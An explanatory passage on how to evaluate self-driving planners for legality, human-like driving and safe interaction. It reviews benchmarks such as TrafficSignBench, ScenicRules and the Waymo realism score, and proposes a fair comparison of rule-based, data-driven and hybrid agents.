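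The UK draft also restricts human data. When developers use it to show that a car is safe, it should come from comparable places and from British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and follow traffic rules. That would rule out the Massachusetts left and most habitual speeding. A strict reading could also exclude a driver who crossed a line to avoid a child, which is the kind of example a car would need in order to learn when a violation is justified.

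The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September 2026, and the final version is due to go before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). The government can't authorise any cars under the Act until both Houses approve the principles.

The draft contains ten principles, including obeying traffic law and behaving predictably, but it doesn't rank them. In Censi and colleagues' terms, it is a rulebook without priorities. Such a rulebook can rank one trajectory above another only if the first is at least as good on every principle. When other drivers are doing 56, a car doing 50 follows the law more closely but may be less predictable, so the draft doesn't settle which speed is right.

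## How is a match with human norms measured?

Testers can measure the effects of driving at the speed limit or at the speed of surrounding traffic without first deciding which is right. A car that keeps to a 50 km/h limit among drivers doing 56 is legal but doesn't drive like them, and whether they can share the road safely depends partly on how those drivers react. Legality, human likeness and safe interaction therefore need separate measures, but many benchmarks combine them in one score.

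Hajieghrary and colleagues worked out how much this can distort a comparison. They ran their four-tier controller in 150 simulated scenes based on Waymo recordings and compared it with a replay of the recorded human drive. Of their 25 evaluation rules, 16 concern safety and traffic law, seven concern smoothness, and two require the car to stay within a few metres of the recorded driver's position. The controller scored 10.1 percentage points below the replay on the two position rules, but only 0.04 points below it on the 16 safety and legal rules. In an equally weighted average of all 25, the position rules would lower the controller's score relative to the replay by 0.8 points, and the safety and legal rules would lower it by 0.03.

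The replay can't lose points on the position rules, because it is always where the recorded driver was. A car that drove just as well in the next lane would fail them. Averages can also hide differences in legal compliance. The controller's compliance with speed limits was 2.3 points below the replay's, mainly in the hardest scenes, although the average over the 16 rules hardly changed.

### Checking the rules

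A rule checker is a program that goes through a drive and records every violation of a formalised rule. Hajieghrary and colleagues measure compliance as the share of all time steps without a violation, including steps in which the rule was irrelevant, so the result depends on how often the rule applied. If someone is waiting at a crossing in 2 percent of the steps and the car never yields, its compliance is still 98 percent. Counting only the steps in which the car should have yielded would give zero.

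A car can also get a good score by doing very little, since a parked car never runs a red light.

Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) deal with both problems in *TrafficSignBench*. They wrote checkers for 34 traffic signs and built scenes in which the sign always matters. A run counts as a success only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination. The signs come from the Russian traffic code, but 84 to 100 percent of them have equivalents in each of the six other countries the team checked.

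Some signs have the same effect or only end a restriction, so the 34 signs produce 29 types of scenario. Six types involve priority, four involve speed, eight involve obstacles and reserved lanes, and 11 involve the choice of route. Each type has 20 test maps taken from real Moscow streets, and each map has ten variations, for a total of 5,800 test scenes. In the priority scenes, a convoy sets off along the main road just as the car arrives at the junction. In many of the routing scenes, the shortest route goes through a forbidden street, but a longer legal route is available.

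These are the results for some of the planners. The last column is the average success rate over the 29 scenario types.

| Planner | Usual driving score | Reached destination | Collided | Obeyed the sign and arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 35.7 | 66.4% | 21.0% | 7.2% |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 35.6 | 67.9% | 27.5% | 3.2% |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 39.6 | 73.7% | 21.0% | 2.9% |
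| PlanT-2 (imitation) | 28.6 | 56.1% | 43.3% | 5.9% |
| PlanT-2, fine-tuned | 74.2 | 74.8% | 12.0% | 72.3% |
| PlanT-2 with rule constraints | 69.2 | 70.7% | 28.5% | 67.3% |
| IDM with rule constraints | 78.2 | 79.2% | 15.9% | 76.9% |
| CaRL with rule constraints | 80.9 | 81.3% | 13.0% | 80.0% |

The standard planners, including four more variants of IDM, succeeded in 2.9 to 9.0 percent of cases. But they had no explicit access to the rules, so this is weak evidence about how well they would obey rules they knew. A planner with no information about a no-entry sign will enter the street if that route is shorter, and none of the standard planners succeeded in more than 1.1 percent of the routing scenes.

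Smirnova and colleagues then added constraints to each planner, such as hard braking before a stop line. The constrained planners had access to the rule each scene tested and succeeded in 64.3 to 80.0 percent of cases. They obeyed the sign in at least 94 percent of runs, so most of their failures came from crashing or getting stuck.

### Learning the signs from lawful examples

Smirnova and colleagues also used the constrained planners to generate training data. They ran all eight in 23,200 training scenes, kept up to two of the best successful drives from each scene, and fine-tuned PlanT-2 on these drives. This raised its success rate from 5.9 to 72.3 percent. They also gave extra weight to the moments when the sign mattered, which counteracts the small influence that rare situations have on the imitation loss.

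The fine-tuned planner obeyed the sign in 96.6 percent of runs. In 24.7 percent of all runs, it obeyed the sign but didn't reach its destination. It complied least often with rules that depend on other road users, obeying them about 81 percent of the time at pedestrian crossings and roundabouts.

To find out whether the planner had really learned to use the signs, they replaced each sign in 580 of the test scenes with an anonymous object in the same place. The success rate fell from 72.8 to 15.4 percent, and compliance from 90.3 to 28.9 percent. Only compliance at pedestrian crossings stayed the same, probably because the road markings and the pedestrians themselves were still visible. (The 90.3 percent is hard to reconcile with the 96.6 percent for all the test scenes, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. But the drop without signs is far larger than this gap.)

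The experiment is good evidence that a network can learn a written rule from examples that follow it. It doesn't show that a network would learn the same rule from recordings of people, because every example came from a planner with the rule built in.

### Why the usual driving score is a poor guide

CaRL and the fine-tuned PlanT-2 reached their destinations almost equally often, but CaRL rarely obeyed the sign along the way. Across the eight standard planners and the fine-tuned one, the rank correlation between the usual driving score and the new success rate was −0.20. A rank correlation is 1 when two measures rank the planners in the same order and −1 when the orders are opposite, so the driving score barely predicted which planners obeyed signs.

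The collision rate was a much better guide, with a correlation of −0.93. But five of the nine planners are versions of IDM, so both figures come from only five different designs. The collision rate was also almost unrelated to success in the routing scenes, where a car can drive the wrong way down an empty street without hitting anything.

TrafficSignBench covers only rules that come from signs, usually one at a time, so it can't show what a planner would do when two rules conflict. The planners also don't have to recognise the signs in camera images.

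### Weighting violations by priority

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, built a benchmark for such conflicts, using the rulebook format of Censi and colleagues. It has 19 rules in seven groups. The default order of the first five groups is:

1. safety-critical rules, which directly affect whether people get hurt
2. road compliance, such as staying on the correct side
3. safety-enhancing rules, such as leaving enough room around other vehicles
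4. social interpretability, which covers rules that make the car easier to predict
5. precautionary measures against risks that may arise later

Progress and passenger comfort come last. The rules include a speed limit but nothing about traffic lights or stop signs, so the benchmark covers only part of what the law requires.

A drive's *error value* is the sum of the weights of all the rules it breaks. The weight of each rule is:

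weight = 2^m

Here m is the number of rules with lower priority. In a rulebook of four rules where the bottom two have equal priority, the weights are 8, 4, 1 and 1. A car that breaks the top rule and one of the bottom rules scores 9. A car that breaks every rule except the top one scores 6, so it does better.

The error value shows which rules the car broke but not how badly. Touching another vehicle at walking pace counts the same as hitting it at 60 km/h. The benchmark measures the size of each violation separately. Higher-ranked rules also add much more to the error value than lower-ranked ones. If all 19 rules were strictly ranked and the value were scaled to run from 0 to 1, breaking only the top rule would give 0.5, while breaking all 16 rules below the top three would give about 0.125.

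The order of the groups can change with the situation. For an ambulance on duty, progress may rank above road compliance. Social interpretability ranks higher at a crowded junction, where hesitation confuses people. A car with weak brakes needs to give more weight to clearance and precaution.

### Does the order match what people prefer?

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues compared their rulebook's default order with an existing dataset in which people chose one trajectory from each pair, across 92 scenarios. They left out progress and comfort because of limits in the data. The rulebook agreed with the majority preference in 80.9 percent of pairs, close to the 82.3 percent of a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, trained on such choices. The typical annotator agreed with the majority about 84 percent of the time, so there was little room to do better.

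Choosing a separate order for each scenario raised agreement to 86 percent. Each order was apparently chosen using the same preferences it was then scored on, so part of this gain may be overfitting. One of these changes was for a scenario in which several pedestrians walked close to the car. The default order favoured swerving away to keep a proper distance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the closeness. A distance threshold alone can't express this sort of norm.

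Small changes to a rule's definition also affect agreement. The default version requires the whole car to be on the correct side of the road. Requiring only the car's centre to be there changed the preferred trajectory in 69 pairs and lowered agreement by two points.

The team then tested two agents, a rule-based planner that follows a given path and a policy trained by reinforcement learning. A search program varied details such as speeds and distances to find failures in 200 common scenarios and 27 based on California collision reports. These are the average error values, scaled from 0 to 1:

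| Scenarios | Rule-based planner | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Common, vehicles only | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| Common, with a pedestrian | 0.124 | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 0.470 | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with pedestrians or cyclists | 0.265 | 0.105 |

The rule-based planner did slightly better in common scenarios and much worse in near-accidents, perhaps because a car that follows a fixed path has few ways to avoid someone else's mistake. Each agent broke at least one rule in 77 to 99 percent of runs. The program searched for failures, so these rates don't estimate how often the agents would break rules in ordinary traffic. The study didn't include an imitation policy or a hybrid.

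### Does it move like people?

The most common measure of human likeness in this field is the realism score from a competition for traffic simulators. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, describe how it works. A simulator receives about one second of recorded traffic and produces 32 versions of the next eight seconds. For each road user, the scoring program sorts the simulated values of a feature, such as speed, into a histogram and looks up the probability p of each value that was actually recorded. The score for that feature is:

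feature score = exp( average of ln p over time )

The 2023 version of the metric has nine features. Four describe movement, three describe distances and collisions between road users, and two describe the car's position relative to the edge of the road. The total score is a weighted average in which collisions and leaving the road count double. The 2025 version, described on Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, adds a feature for running red lights.

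Even a perfect copy doesn't score 1. If a recorded car spends half the time at 30 km/h and half at 40, and the simulator reproduces this exactly 32 times, the speed score is only 0.5, because the histogram pools speeds from the whole drive and gives each speed a probability of 0.5. Like the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test that HAVA passed, this part of the score ignores the order of the speeds, although the acceleration feature captures some of that order.

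The scale has also changed between versions. In the 2023 version, random movement scored 0.155 and the recorded drives scored 0.722. Distelzweig and colleagues, using the 2024 version, reported 0.41 and 0.80. A score of 0.70 would be almost as good as the recordings on the first scale, but only about three quarters of the way from random movement to the recordings on the second.

A simulator can get much of the score without learning from people. SUMO, which has fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, scored 0.653 in Liang's (2025) *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*. The separate parts of the score are more informative than the total. In Distelzweig and colleagues' crowded scenes, IDM got about 90 percent of the recorded drivers' score for position on the road but only half of their score for movement. Movement includes how sharply a car accelerates, which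 is the norm that hybrid methods try to learn, so a simulator can match people poorly on that norm and still get a good total.

Different driving styles can also get nearly the same total score. Distelzweig and colleagues trained one policy that could drive aggressively, normally or cautiously, and the three styles scored 0.68, 0.69 and 0.68. But the cautious cars were on average 14 metres from the recorded drivers' positions, compared with about 5 metres for the aggressive ones.

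Variety also raises the score. Montali and colleagues found that 32 different futures scored 11 percent higher than 32 copies of the most likely one. Rewarding variety makes sense for simulated traffic, which should include all sorts of drivers, but less sense for a self-driving car, which ought to make the same good choice every time.

Realism measures how closely a policy matches what people do, including their bad habits. A more realistic policy isn't necessarily safer. SMART was more realistic than the spiced self-play policies but caused more collisions.

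### Can people interact with it safely?

The simplest measure of interaction is the collision rate. Like rule compliance, it means little unless testers also record whether the car reaches its destination. Many testers count at-fault collisions separately, but the criteria for fault can excuse bad driving. For example, if a collision counts as at-fault only when the other vehicle is in front, a car that brakes hard for no reason and gets hit from behind is never at fault. Reporting all collisions alongside the at-fault ones makes such cases easier to notice.

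The results also depend on how the other road users are simulated. Replayed vehicles can't react to the car being tested, and *Towards learning-based planning* warns that such a simulation quickly diverges from reality once that car departs from the recording. Montali and colleagues write that replay makes other drivers seem far more aggressive than they are, while IDM makes them too accommodating.

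Replay can change which planner looks better. These are scores out of 100 in Distelzweig and colleagues' 1,000 crowded scenes for a self-play policy and for SMART, which learned by imitation:

| Other vehicles | Self-play policy | SMART |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | 37 | 38 |
| Copies of SMART | 47 | 37 |
| IDM | 45 | 28 |
| Cautious learned drivers | 40 | 10 |

In replayed traffic, SMART and the self-play policy differ by one point, which is within the variation between training runs. SMART probably does as well there because it tends to go where the recorded driver went, and the replayed vehicles left room for that driver. With every other kind of traffic, the self-play policy leads by 10 points or more, which is larger than that variation.

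A policy can also overfit to replay, so testing only in replay can lead to choosing the wrong policy. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies directly against replayed human drivers. In replayed traffic, these policies had an at-fault collision rate of 0.2 to 0.3 percent, less than half that of the best spiced self-play policies. When they drove among copies of themselves, the rate rose to between 0.8 and 1.2 percent, while spiced policies with 30 minutes of human data collided in 0.2 percent of runs.

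Simulated drivers that react to the car make a test better only if they react as people do. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov et al., 2025) points out that IDM vehicles cannot react to vehicles in the next lane, so they can't show whether a human driver would let the car merge. In nuPlan, pedestrians and cyclists follow recorded paths even in the "reactive" tests, because its designers found their behaviour too hard to model. Those tests therefore can't measure how a pedestrian responds to a car that hesitates at a crossing.

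Researchers can check a test by running the recorded human drive through it. On randomly chosen nuPlan scenarios, Peng and colleagues found that the human drive scored 76 among IDM vehicles and 94 among vehicles that had learned from recorded traffic. If a competent human driver loses a quarter of the points, the problem is probably in the test.

### Testing with live people

Only live tests show how real people respond. The volunteers in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (2026) each made 20 crossings around a real self-driving vehicle with a safety passenger on board. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 m/s (0.7 km/h), and the pedestrians had to slow down in proportion, but hardly anyone would feel threatened by a vehicle that slow. Yang and colleagues' crossing game had more natural speeds but no physical risk.

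In live tests, researchers can also ask participants how they perceived the interaction. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) argues that neither recorded trajectories nor simulated partners can provide this information. For example, a driver may brake in time for a car that pulls out and still think it should have waited. A questionnaire could record this as a broken social norm even though the encounter would look safe in the trajectories.

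### A fair comparison

The HAVA experiment can't show whether a hybrid agent is better than a rule-only or data-only agent at junctions where drivers have to give way. Its "human" drivers were simulated, and the data-only agent drove without the safety enforcement that the others had.

All three agents should drive at the same junctions, with the same observations, network size and amount of training. The observations must include the signs, or the data-only agent will fail for the same reason as the standard planners in TrafficSignBench. Every agent should face the same test scenes, as in Hajieghrary and colleagues' study, so that the team can compare results scene by scene.

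Each agent should train and drive once with a safety filter and once without it, which makes six versions. The team should record how often the filter intervenes, because otherwise a dangerous policy that the filter often corrects could look as good as a safe one.

When tuning the agents, the team should try the same number of settings for each, say 20, and choose among them at junctions that aren't in the final test. The rule-only agent's settings should include a penalty on acceleration. The team should then train each agent several times with its chosen setting. Over three runs, the score of Distelzweig and colleagues' hybrid in replayed traffic had a standard deviation of almost six points, enough to reverse a close result.

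The human data should come from recordings of real drivers, and the team should hold out whole junctions rather than random moments. Otherwise an agent could do well by memorising how people drive at one corner. The team should also run the held-out human drives through all the tests. Comparing one half of those drivers with the other would show how much people differ among themselves, and no agent needs to match them more closely than that.

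The team should then report three sets of results without adding them up:

| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Is it legal? | Violations of each rule per opportunity, their size, and whether the car arrived |
| Does it drive like people? | Speed, acceleration and gaps in the same situations, compared over whole drives |
| Can people interact with it? | At-fault and total collisions, how hard others had to brake, and what live participants thought |

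Measuring human likeness requires two reference groups: all held-out drivers, and the held-out drivers who obeyed the law. If 60 percent of all drivers exceed the speed limit, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic comparing their speeds as a whole group with those of a car that never speeds is at least 0.6, however naturally the car otherwise drives. Comparing the car with only the lawful drivers removes this penalty for obeying the limit.

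To test interaction, the agents should meet several kinds of simulated traffic, including kinds they never trained with, and then a smaller number of people. The simulations have to be large because collisions are rare. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between at-fault rates of 0.6 and 0.9 percent, the team would need roughly 13,000 independent scenes per agent. A live study can't include nearly that many, so it should measure braking, waiting and opinions instead of crashes.

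The team could also compare the six versions to find where any advantage came from. If the data-only agent with the filter did as well as the hybrid with the filter, the written rules would be needed only while the car drives, not during training. If the rule-only agent with a well-chosen acceleration penalty moved as much like people as the hybrid, the learned norms would have added little. The case for a hybrid would be strongest if it broke no more rules than the rule-only agent, resembled lawful drivers as closely as the data-only agent, and made live participants brake less than either of those agents did.
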